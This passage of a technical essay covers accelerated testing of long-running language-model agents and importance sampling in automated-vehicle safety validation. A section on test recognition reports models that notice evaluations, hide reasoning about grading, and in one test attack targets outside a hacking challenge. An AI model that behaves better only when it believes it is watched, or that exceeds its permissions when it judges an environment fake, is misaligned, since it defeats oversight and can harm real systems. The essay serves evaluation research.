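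The factor of 6.7 doesn't convert to normal use because the user was pressing the model in every conversation. It compares more abrupt pressure with smoother pressure, rather than an insistent customer with an ordinary one. Eight turns is also very short compared with the 500 hours the agent has to last.

The same study reports that the total change over a conversation had the opposite effect and made survival 1.4 to 2.6 times longer. The researchers suggest that models adapt to a shifting conversation, which would matter for any test that adds variety. But the total grows with every turn, so conversations that last longer tend to accumulate higher totals. Li and colleagues argue that the result is not an artifact because two types of statistical model agree, but both use the same running total. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the highest totals had a median survival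 of only 4.2 turns, compared with nearly 8 in the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

The result is more useful for monitoring. A version of the model gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also gave a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. A tester could watch for the same signs during a long run.

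If every simulated customer in a test of a shop's agent is insistent, the test can show how often the agent gives in and which arguments work. To predict failures in real use, the tester also has to find out how many of the shop's customers behave like that. Hidden instructions on web pages make prediction harder, because an attacker can change them once they stop working, so there may be no stable rate to measure.

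### Sorting the candidates

| Stress | Failure it might bring forward | What to count | Main risk | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping idle time | Failures that come with work | Working hours | Removes failures that happen while waiting | Use rate |
| More changes and similar facts | Use of an outdated or wrong fact | Changes, up to the number at hour 500 | Unrealistic mix of events | Use rate |
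| Smaller context window | Instructions lost in summaries | Compactions | Tasks no longer fit; crowding disappears | Real stress |
| More tool faults | Poor recovery from a failed call | Faults per 1,000 calls | Faults overlap | Use rate if the normal rate is known, otherwise a search |
| Planted errors | Errors that lead to more errors | Errors in the record | Too many errors, or the wrong kind | Real stress |
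| Pressure and traps | Giving in or breaking a rule | Attempts per conversation | No known link to ordinary use | Search for weak points |

A use-rate test needs the fewest assumptions, because the agent faces the same events as in deployment, only closer together. A test that instead raises the stress makes each hour harder for the agent, so the tester needs a measured relationship between stress and failure. A search for weak points, such as HALT, doesn't predict the agent's lifetime.

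The tester can combine several of these in one 48-hour run. Skipping the waits gives a factor of 4. The window then has to provide only another 2.6, so it can stay at about 89,000 tokens instead of shrinking to 37,000. A new discount code every 58 minutes brings the number of codes to 50. If the assumptions behind each factor hold, and no stress changes the effect of another, the 48 hours stand for a different period of normal use for each kind of failure:

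| Cause of failure | What 48 hours of testing stand for |
|---|---|
| A difficult error report | 192 hours |
| An instruction lost in compaction | 500 hours |
| An outdated discount code | 500 hours |
| Errors that lead to more errors | Unknown |
| An insistent customer | No conversion |

The error reports limit how far the test can get. Each copy handles 320 of them, while about 833 would arrive in the company's 500 hours. The tester could get further if the provider ran the same model on faster hardware, or if the copies started with a prefilled history that stood in for the earlier weeks.

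## Checking whether a stress has changed the failure

A 48-hour test with a small context window can substitute for 500 ordinary hours only if the small window makes the agent fail in the same way, but sooner. A tester can partly check this by running stressed and ordinary copies of the agent side by side.

### Comparing stressed and ordinary copies

Suppose the tester prepares 20 scenarios for the shop's agent and divides the copies into three groups:

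| Group | Copies | Context window | Rate of compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 200,000 tokens | Normal |
| Moderate stress | 40 | 110,000 tokens | Twice normal |
| Strong stress | 40 | 65,000 tokens | Four times normal |

Every group gets the same scenarios, and each copy runs for 48 hours or until it fails. At the earlier price, this costs at most about $86,000. The ordinary group is the largest because its copies fail least often. The scenarios still have to be hard enough to make some ordinary copies fail. Suppose 24 of the 80 (30%) fail within 48 hours.

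The tester then works through these steps:

1. Before the runs, write down the expected failure mechanisms and the evidence that would identify each one.
2. Ask someone who doesn't know which group a run belongs to to classify each failure.
3. Compare the kinds of failure. A kind that appears only under stress may be a product of the stress, although 24 ordinary failures are too few to be sure. A kind that causes one ordinary failure in ten has an 8% chance of being absent from all 24.
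4. For each mechanism, compare how long the groups take to reach the same share of failures.
5. Use the early results to predict later failures in the ordinary group, then check the prediction.

For the last step, suppose the early results give factors of 2 and 4. The share of copies that have failed should then be the same in the moderate group at hour 24, the strong group at hour 12 and the ordinary group at hour 48. If 12 of the 40 copies in each stressed group have failed by those times, we would expect 24 of the 80 ordinary copies to fail by hour 48. Any result from 13 to 35 could differ from 24 by chance, so the check catches only large errors.

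The tester should therefore leave the surviving ordinary copies running after the deadline. Their results at hour 500 will come too late for the first decision, but the tester can use them to confirm or withdraw the factor before anyone relies on it again. The researchers who aged a web server checked their prediction this way.

### Why the curve may shift but not change its slope

An acceleration factor of 4 divides every copy's life by 4. In logarithms, with A as the factor, this is a subtraction:

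log(t/A) = log t - log A

If a stress divides every failure time by the same factor, the survival curve shifts left on a logarithmic time axis without changing shape. If the stressed curve is steeper or flatter than the ordinary one, no single shift can make them match.

The next table shows two possible results for the strong group, with the factor in brackets. The ordinary copies have a constant hazard. In the steeper case, the strong group has a Weibull shape of 2.

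| Share of copies that have failed | Ordinary group | Strong group, same slope | Strong group, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 hours | 3.5 hours (4.0) | 6.5 hours (2.2) |
| 20% | 30 hours | 7.5 hours (4.0) | 9.5 hours (3.2) |
| 30% | 48 hours | 12 hours (4.0) | 12 hours (4.0) |

A tester who looked only at the last row would calculate a factor of 4 in both cases. When the slopes match, the strong group's 48 hours are equivalent to 192 ordinary hours. In the steeper case, the factor keeps growing and reaches about 16 by hour 48, when nearly all the strong copies have failed. But the tester could learn this only from ordinary runs of about 770 hours, longer than the runs the test was supposed to replace.

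Escobar and Meeker also allow for a stress that speeds up failure over some periods and slows it over others, so that the two curves cross. A smaller context window could do this to an agent by causing early failures in jobs that no longer fit and preventing late failures from a crowded context.

Each mechanism needs its own comparison, since a stress can speed up one more than another. With this many copies, the test would detect a change in the Weibull shape from 1 to 2 roughly four times out of five, but a change from 1 to 1.3 only about one time in five. Even if the curves match, the stress may have masked a slower mechanism.

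### Two changes to the context in Mittal's study

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* contains data suited to this comparison. Its author, Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI, used 10,664 runs across nine models to investigate whether agents fail because they take many steps or because their context gets long. In three of the four kinds of task, the model followed a list of instructions, such as updating account balances, tracking a variable among distractions or editing a string of characters. These tasks had 2 to 32 steps, and Mittal presented each one in three ways.

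The results are in log-odds. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4.

| Version | What the model receives | Change in log-odds when the steps double | Odds left after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | -0.44 | 64% |
| Shortened context | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and limited history | -0.69 | 50% |
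| Single prompt | All instructions at once | -0.40 | 67% |

Shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, and the difference from the natural version is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000003). With a single prompt, success was lower from the start but fell at about the same rate (p = 0.51).

Mittal doesn't treat either change as an accelerated test, so this interpretation is not the paper's. The shortened context would be a failed acceleration because its factor changes with task length. If it did no harm at 2 steps, each of its steps would count as about 1.5 natural steps in a 4-step task and nearly 5 in a 32-step task. The single prompt is a possible acceleration. If it lowered the log-odds by 0.84 at every length, and each doubling of the number of steps lowers them by about 0.42, then 8 steps in one prompt would be as hard as 32 natural ones. That would be a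 constant factor of 4, though *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* does not report one.

Mittal's explanation for the steeper decline fits this reading. Shortening the context removes text the agent wrote earlier in the run, and Mittal considers losing that text a different kind of failure from overlooking a fact in a long document. A smaller window could harm the shop's agent in the same way.

However, a steeper slope can also come from a pure shift if the curve bends on this scale. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a stress makes one step as risky as four unstressed steps. The factor is then exactly 4 at every length, yet the average log-odds slope between 2 and 32 steps changes from -0.77 to -1.06. The single prompt lowered success without making the slope steeper, which counts against this explanation, but comparing task lengths at equal success rates would be a better test. A p-value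 of 0.51 also doesn't prove that two slopes are equal, and the single prompt's true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.3 to -0.5.

Even if the single prompt is a valid acceleration, it wouldn't help with the shop's agent, which has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. The same is true of the agent in Mittal's fourth task, which follows a hidden chain where each tool call reveals where to go next. Success fell sharply within 16 steps. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% at 16.

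The study is also limited by having a single author, synthetic tasks, and mostly old or small models. The proprietary models are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. According to the text, eight of the nine models were perfect or nearly perfect on the fourth task at two steps, but the results show seven.

Mittal argues that the hazard, the chance of failure per step, is constant, yet average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The paper takes this drop as a sign that the hazard rises. But it also reports that agents rarely recover from an error, and in that case accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed the same.

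The projections for well-known benchmarks are harder to explain. The paper says they follow from an average per-step success rate of 0.61, which would give about 2% at 8 steps (0.61^8), but it reports 42%. A result of 42% at 8 steps requires a rate of about 0.90, and the paper's 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986, so no single rate produces both. Averaging over models with very different rates could produce such a pattern, but the paper describes a different calculation. The slopes don't depend on these projections.

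### When the agent recognizes a test

Unlike a chip in an oven, a language model can behave differently because it is being tested. The agent could realize that the shop isn't real if it sees three weeks' worth of discount codes in two days, or a long line of furious customers.

Suppose the true factor is 4, but half of the strong group recognizes the test and then never breaks a rule, while the ordinary copies notice nothing. The factor would appear to be 1.9 when 10% of the copies have failed and 1.6 when 30% have. Failures in the strong group would also level off at 50%, so the tester would predict that at most half of the ordinary copies fail by hour 500, when 98% of them actually would.

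A share of one half is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at a lower one, where GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo considered the model's low rate of misbehavior weak evidence about its alignment.

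Models express less awareness of being tested when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with coding agents and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last part of each, with another model imitating the tools. The reasoning expressed awareness in 9.6% of these reruns, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Part of that gap may come from differences between models, because several different models did the original work. OpenAI also asked a judge model to pick the real run from each pair, and it wrongly chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

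OpenAI then left out every task in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had expressed awareness. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, so expressed awareness doesn't explain its advantage, though unexpressed awareness still could.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts could be told apart from real ones using the internal activity of all six models studied. OpenAI found in March 2026 that, in a test of log falsification, the share of samples in which one model's written reasoning discussed grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release. The company couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

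In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models recognize tests without being asked, or whether they change their behavior.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed that model's internal signs of recognizing a test. Some misbehavior became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but the effects on other evaluations were limited. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models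 behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. A tester therefore can't correct a failure rate simply by removing the runs in which the model recognized the test.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before acting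 outside their permissions.

This probably matters more for some of the shop agent's failures than for others. Recognizing a test won't help the agent find a discount code that its search doesn't return, but it could easily affect whether the agent changes billing records.

A comparison with the ordinary copies can't show the whole effect, because they also work in an imitation shop and may recognize it, so the tester needs transcripts from the real shop too. A separate copy of the model can rate how much the transcripts from the real shop, the ordinary group and the stressed groups look like real use. Asking the agents in the test could alert them. The real transcripts should come from the same family of models as the agents being tested, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use.

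Varying the scenarios also helps. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test. The set consisted of many similar variants of only three scenarios. One measure of test awareness may also not be enough. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions between earlier models and Claude Opus 4.8.

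### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary group has almost no failures | Scenarios too easy, or too few copies | Calculate no factor yet |
| A kind of failure appears only under stress | The stress created it | Leave out that stress level and ask whether the failure could happen in the shop |
| Many stressed copies fail in the first hour | Overload | Lower the stress |
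| The factor at 10% failed differs from the factor at 30% | The slope has changed | Don't convert test hours into ordinary hours |
| Twice as many compactions don't halve the time to failure | Compactions are the wrong thing to count | Measure how often each compaction loses an instruction |
| Failures under stress level off | Some copies may have recognized the test | Read their reasoning and compare it with the ordinary group's |
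| Stressed transcripts look more like tests than ordinary ones | Unrealistic events or pace | Build the stress from events in the shop's own records |
| More ordinary copies fail late than predicted | A mechanism that the stress doesn't speed up | Withdraw the factor and examine the late failures |

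## Importance sampling in the testing of automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles can shorten their tests without an acceleration factor by using importance sampling. They make dangerous situations more common than on real roads, then correct the result for the difference in frequency. This makes rare situations occur sooner but does not speed up aging.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving a tester would need without importance sampling. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low at 95% confidence, according to the zero-failure formula with miles in place of runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

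A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is low enough, takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Ordinary crashes are much more common. Police and insurers hear of about 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the crash rate is low enough.

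Testers need to drive an automated vehicle hundreds of millions of miles only because almost nothing dangerous happens on most of them. The later miles are no harder for the car than the early ones.

### Counting each crash by its weight

Let x stand for a situation on the road, such as another car cutting in ahead at a certain speed and distance. On real roads, x makes up a share p(x) of all situations, and the tested car crashes in it with probability f(x). The crash rate per situation is the sum over all situations:

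rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

The tester now chooses a different distribution, q, in which dangerous situations are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

This is the average result of a test that draws its situations from q and counts each crash as p(x)/q(x) crashes. With n runs, the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that crashed)

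If a situation is ten times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as a tenth of a crash. The resulting estimate is right on average for any q that includes every situation in which the car could crash. But the tester must know p before starting, and p was unknown in the face recognition test with twins.

Suppose cut-ins come in three kinds:

| Cut-in | Share on real roads (p) | Share in the test (q) | Weight (p/q) | Chance of a crash |
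|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0 |
| Close | 0.99% | 30% | 0.033 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Very close | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 1 in 10 |

The true rate is about 20 crashes per million cut-ins, so a test of 10,000 ordinary cut-ins would have an 18% chance of producing at least one crash. In 10,000 cut-ins drawn from q, the tester can expect 3 crashes from close cut-ins and 500 from very close ones. The weights of these crashes add up to 3 × 0.033 + 500 × 0.0002 = 0.199. Dividing by 10,000 gives 19.9 per million, the true rate.

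Half of that estimate comes from only three crashes, so its standard error is about 29%. The tester can get a more precise estimate by making the test less dangerous. If q consists of 1% roomy, 90% close and 9% very close cut-ins, the same 10,000 runs produce 99 crashes instead of 503, but the standard error falls to 17%. The extra very close cut-ins in the first plan mostly repeated what the tester already knew. Matching the first plan's precision with ordinary cut-ins would take about 600,000 runs, and matching the second's would take 1.7 million.

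### Lane changes in Ann Arbor

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cut-ins like these. Its p came from a project that recorded ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Cameras in 98 cars captured 403,581 lane changes, and the researchers used the roughly 174,000 in which the gap to the car behind was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car that changed lanes, the size of the gap and the time until a collision if neither driver reacted. They fitted standard probability formulas to the gap and the time, so they could simulate closer cut-ins than most drivers ever make.

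They chose q in rounds, starting from p. In each round they simulated 100 lane changes drawn from the current q, or 500 when studying crashes. They then shifted q toward the gaps and times that had led to trouble, counting each case by its weight.

The ideal q would draw only situations that end in a crash, in the same proportions as on real roads. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would be enough to find it. But a tester would need to know the crash rate already to construct this q, so the rounds only bring q closer to the ideal.

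The tested car was a computer model with cruise control and an emergency brake based on a 2011 Volvo. Zhao and colleagues report speed-ups of about 2,800 times for conflicts (in which the car came too close), 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries. These speed-ups are measured in miles, and much of the gain comes from simulating only the few seconds around each lane change and skipping the 7.6 miles of driving between one and the next. For conflicts, this accounts for a factor of about 170. Importance sampling accounts for the other factor of 16, by reducing the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364.

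The researchers checked the results by also simulating lane changes drawn directly from p, and the two estimates converged. This confirms that the weights were correct but provides no evidence about a real Volvo, and the researchers say that their brake model may not represent the real system well.

### Why long runs break the method

A cut-in is over in seconds, but a drive consists of thousands of decisions by surrounding drivers. If the tester changes the odds at every step, the weight of the whole run is the product of the weights of all the steps:

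W = p1/q1 × p2/q2 × ... × pT/qT

Suppose a driver ahead brakes hard in 2% of steps on real roads, and the tester raises this to 8%. A step with hard braking then has a weight of 0.25, and a step without it has a weight of 0.98/0.92, or 1.065. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average of the squared weight, called the second moment, is about 1.05. The second moment matters because it determines how much the estimate scatters. If the steps are independent, it multiplies with each one:

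| Steps with changed odds | Second moment of the weight (1.05^T) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The number of runs needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the weights, which increases with the number of steps. With 20 steps, about four runs in five have a weight between 0.2 and 3.5, and the tester can average them without trouble. With 1,000 steps, a typical run has about 80 hard brakings and a weight of around 10^-23. The average weight is still 1, but nearly all of it comes from runs so rare that the tester will never see one, so an estimate based on the runs that do occur would be close to zero even if the car is dangerous.

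Feng, Yan and colleagues (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021) avoid this by changing the odds only at critical steps. At every other step, q equals p, so the weight is 1 and the second moment doesn't grow. They prove that the scatter then depends on the changed decisions and on a term that shrinks as those decisions have more influence on whether the car crashes.

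This approach suits road traffic, where most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. In the United States in 2018, 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries came from crashes with one or two vehicles. It wouldn't suit a failure that builds up over thousands of small steps, such as errors slowly accumulating in an agent's notes, because the outcome doesn't depend on a few moments.

### Changing one maneuver in sixty

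The 2021 study simulated highway traffic around the tested car. The researchers took p from the Ann Arbor project and a second Michigan project in which 108 drivers used instrumented cars. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 meters per second, in daylight and on dry roads, which left more than 186 million data points. Every second, each surrounding car in the simulation made one of 33 maneuvers, either a lane change to the left or right or one of 31 accelerations. Each maneuver was as frequent as it was among real drivers in the same position. To check p, the researchers simulated about 20,000 kilometers of traffic and found that the speeds and gaps were very similar to those in the recordings.

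For q, the researchers gave each possible maneuver a score:

score = how often drivers make the maneuver × chance that it leads to a crash

The second factor depends on how the tested car reacts, which the researchers treated as unknown, so they estimated the factor with simple standard models of driving. At each step they found the surrounding car with the highest total score. If that score was above zero, they drew that car's maneuver from p with probability e and according to the scores with probability 1 - e. All the other cars followed p.

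The mixture protects the estimate if the scores are wrong. Because q is never less than e × p, the weight for a single changed maneuver cannot exceed 1/e. With e at 0.5, a crash that the scores failed to predict has a weight of at most 2 if the run contains one changed maneuver, and this limit doubles with each additional one. The protection applies only to the maneuvers that the tester changes.

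The researchers changed 5 or 6 of the more than 350 maneuvers that nearby cars made per mile. They tested two models of an automated car in runs of 400 meters and compared how many runs each method needed for a margin of error of 30%. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 500 for the first model and about 6,000 for the second. These factors are rough. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times at each of three settings of e, the factors calculated from the averages were about 240 to 390 for the first model and 15,000 to 62,000 for the second.

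The second model crashed in 4.6% of the altered runs, nearly 300,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The speed-up in testing was far smaller because the crashes had very unequal weights, so a developer who advertised the factor of 300,000 would exaggerate the test's value.

Feng and colleagues also ran enough ordinary simulations to compare the methods for each of five kinds of collision, such as the tested car hitting another from behind or two cars moving into the same lane. The weighted rates agreed with the ordinary ones within the margin of error. This is a stronger check than comparing totals, where too many crashes of one kind could offset too few of another.

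### A neural network as the traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hand-made mixture with a neural network that sets the probability, at each critical moment, that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move. The researchers trained the network by trial and error to minimize the variance of the estimate.

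Ordinary training failed because almost all steps were uneventful and the network learned nothing from them. The researchers removed those steps from the training data and joined the critical ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, describes this as discarding the long spans in which everyone behaves as expected and keeping moments such as another driver running a red light. In the highway simulations, this removed about 99.7% to 99.8% of steps. A 25-kilometer trip at 30 meters per second, with ten steps per second, has about 8,300 steps, of which about 20 would remain.

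The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on a highway track and on Mcity's urban track. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which fed them into the Lincoln's view of the road. The table compares the number of runs in these studies:

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Weighted runs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, conflicts (2016) | 5,900 | 364 | 16 |
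| Highway, 400 m, first car model (2021) | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| Highway, 400 m, second car model (2021) | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| Highway, 400 m, two lanes (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Highway, 25 km (2023) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany (2023) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

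The long trips need fewer runs than the short ones but more total driving. The 1,800 trips of 25 kilometers add up to 45,000 kilometers, and the 91,000 short runs to about 36,000.

In the 400-meter simulation, the researchers verified the crash rate with 234 million ordinary runs. Nobody can drive 21 million ordinary tests on a track, so the speed-ups for the real car depend on a calculated comparison. With only 117 tests, it is also easy to miss a kind of crash entirely. A crash that occurs once in 1,000 weighted runs would have an 89% chance of never appearing, and the margin of error wouldn't reveal the gap because the tester calculates it from the same 117 runs.

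One version of the training, in which the network learned from runs that followed its own latest choices, produced a test that underestimated the crash rate. The share of runs that ended in a crash had risen during training, which looked like progress. When the network instead learned from runs that followed a fixed set of choices, the estimate agreed with ordinary simulation. The researchers could tell which version was right only because they had the ordinary simulation results to compare with.

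### Mistakes that the comparison can't reveal

In all the simulations, the weighted and ordinary runs used the same p and the same simulator. Comparing them can therefore reveal a bad q or a mistake in the weights, but not an error in p or the simulator, which would affect both kinds of run equally.

In the example with three kinds of cut-in, suppose very close ones are three times as common in another city. The crash rate there would be about 40 per million instead of 20. The tester can calculate this by reweighting the old crashes, without repeating the test, but someone has to notice that the city is different. The 2021 study's p covers dry Michigan highways in daylight, so it can't be used to support a claim about wet roads or night driving.

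Dangerous maneuvers also have the fewest recordings. In the 2021 study, a maneuver that no recorded driver made in a given position has a p of zero, so it never occurs in the test, whatever q is. The 2016 study's fitted formulas allow unrecorded cut-ins, but the estimated frequency of the closest ones then depends on the formula. More data would help with both problems. According to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, from CCAT, a transportation research center in Michigan, sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit now supply driving records for Mcity's simulations.

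A q that misses a kind of failure is hard to detect even if it gives every situation some probability. Suppose low sun blinds the car's camera in one out of 100,000 roomy cut-ins, and the car crashes. Because roomy cut-ins are so common, this raises the true rate from about 20 per million to 30. The first test plan includes only 2,000 of them, so 98 times out of 100 no such crash happens and the estimate stays at about 20. In the other two cases, a single crash with a weight of 4.95 pushes the estimate above 500. The estimate is right on average over many runs of the plan, but no single run comes close to the true rate.

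The tester chose that q because they believed roomy cut-ins were harmless. Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows roughly where the danger is, and it can make an unexpected danger harder to find. Some ordinary runs are a useful safeguard because their results don't depend on the tester's belief. Feng and colleagues also suggest using results from a car's earlier versions to predict where the next version is likely to crash. This would improve the scores but could miss the same dangers that earlier testing missed.

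The simulator can leave out a danger altogether. The 2021 study doesn't test how well the car perceives its surroundings, so low sun could never cause a crash there. Every lane change takes exactly one second, and all the other drivers choose their maneuvers independently. The 2023 study covers the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles, but not weather, road signs or faulty digital information. Putting a real car on a track removes doubts about its brakes and steering, but the model still determines how the traffic behaves.

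### Measuring a rate or searching for crashes

Much recent research on vehicle testing looks for crashes without estimating how often they would happen. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that mixes real and simulated vehicles. If the tested car performs well, the software makes the surrounding cars more aggressive until it finds the car's limits. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) starts from reconstructed accidents in China and searches for variations that are dangerous for Baidu's Apollo driving software. The search found about 97% of the variations that led to a crash.

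Like HALT, these tests find failures for engineers to repair but don't measure how often those failures would happen on the road, so they can't show whether the car is safer than a human driver. For example, two cars may each crash in 50 of the variations, even though the situations where one crashes occur every day and those where the other crashes almost never occur.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) keeps the weighted approach and proposes two tests, one of specific scenarios and one of how well the car handles traffic as a whole. Both build p from driving records, then generate q to make dangerous events more common. Together, they could show which situations a car handles badly as well as its overall crash rate.

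There is still no agreed standard for such evidence. In 2021 Feng and colleagues knew of no standard procedure for testing automated vehicles, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that the many published methods remain fragmented. It asks testers to state their assumptions about the tested system and how they would validate those assumptions. To assess a weighted crash rate, a regulator would need to know at least where p comes from, which conditions it covers, and how much of the estimate comes from the few crashes with the largest weights. In the example, three of the 503 crashes in 10,000 runs supply half of the estimate, so the crash count alone makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

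A weighted crash rate, like any reliability claim, applies only to the software version that was tested. Nobody can drive 275 million miles after each update, but 117 runs on a test track are feasible. The 2023 study also tested a second car model with traffic that the researchers hadn't retrained for it. The estimate was still accurate and took about 1,000 times less testing than with ordinary runs, so a developer may be able to reuse the same q for a new version. Reuse is riskiest when an update introduces a new kind of mistake, because the old q may almost never create the situations that trigger it.

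## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents from fewer runs

A tester who wants a weighted failure rate for the shop's agent has to account for both the model's partly random word choice and events in the shop that nobody can schedule. The word choice is easier to handle than traffic, but the events are harder.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate exactly how likely the model and an altered version of it were to write the same text. Importance sampling uses the ratio of these two probabilities to weight each sample.

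For outside events, the agent's tester is worse off than a vehicle tester:

| What the test needs | Automated vehicle | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the tested system's own choices | Usually unknown | Exact, for whoever holds the weights |
| Frequency of outside events | Estimated from recorded traffic | Rarely recorded, hardly ever over weeks |
| Copies of one moment in a run | Easy in a simulator | Easy for the agent and its files, not for customers |
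| Length of the stretch that leads to failure | Mostly seconds | Seconds to weeks |

A company that has never run an agent for three weeks has no recordings of runs that long. Other companies' failure records don't fill the gap because, as Pan and colleagues point out, those records rarely include how many hours the agents had run or how many tool calls they had made. Without one of those numbers, the company can't calculate a failure rate.

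### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing, and a typical one fell in about one in 110,000 episodes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting position. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers used failures already recorded while training earlier, weaker versions.

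| Task | Ordinary episodes | Episodes with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. For the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller in those two rows because the test must cover every kind of failure, not just one that is easy to find, and that includes failures to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

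To estimate a rate, the researchers drew starting positions from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

Here p(x) is the normal frequency of position x, and f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from it. If the predicted chance is 100 times as high for one position as for another equally common one, the test uses the first only 10 times as often. The square root appears because the same position sometimes leads to a failure and sometimes doesn't.

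The predictor also helped the researchers choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell during ordinary testing, so the researchers had no basis for ranking those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they could expect to pick using ordinary testing.

All of this assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the weighted one, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The company with the shop could similarly use failures of last year's model to decide which error reports deserve more runs. But the starting position strongly affects the outcome of a short episode, while the first error report is little help in predicting what happens at hour 400. A predictor for the shop's agent would need the agent's whole saved state as input, as well as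 examples of states that led to failure.

### Rare outputs of a single model

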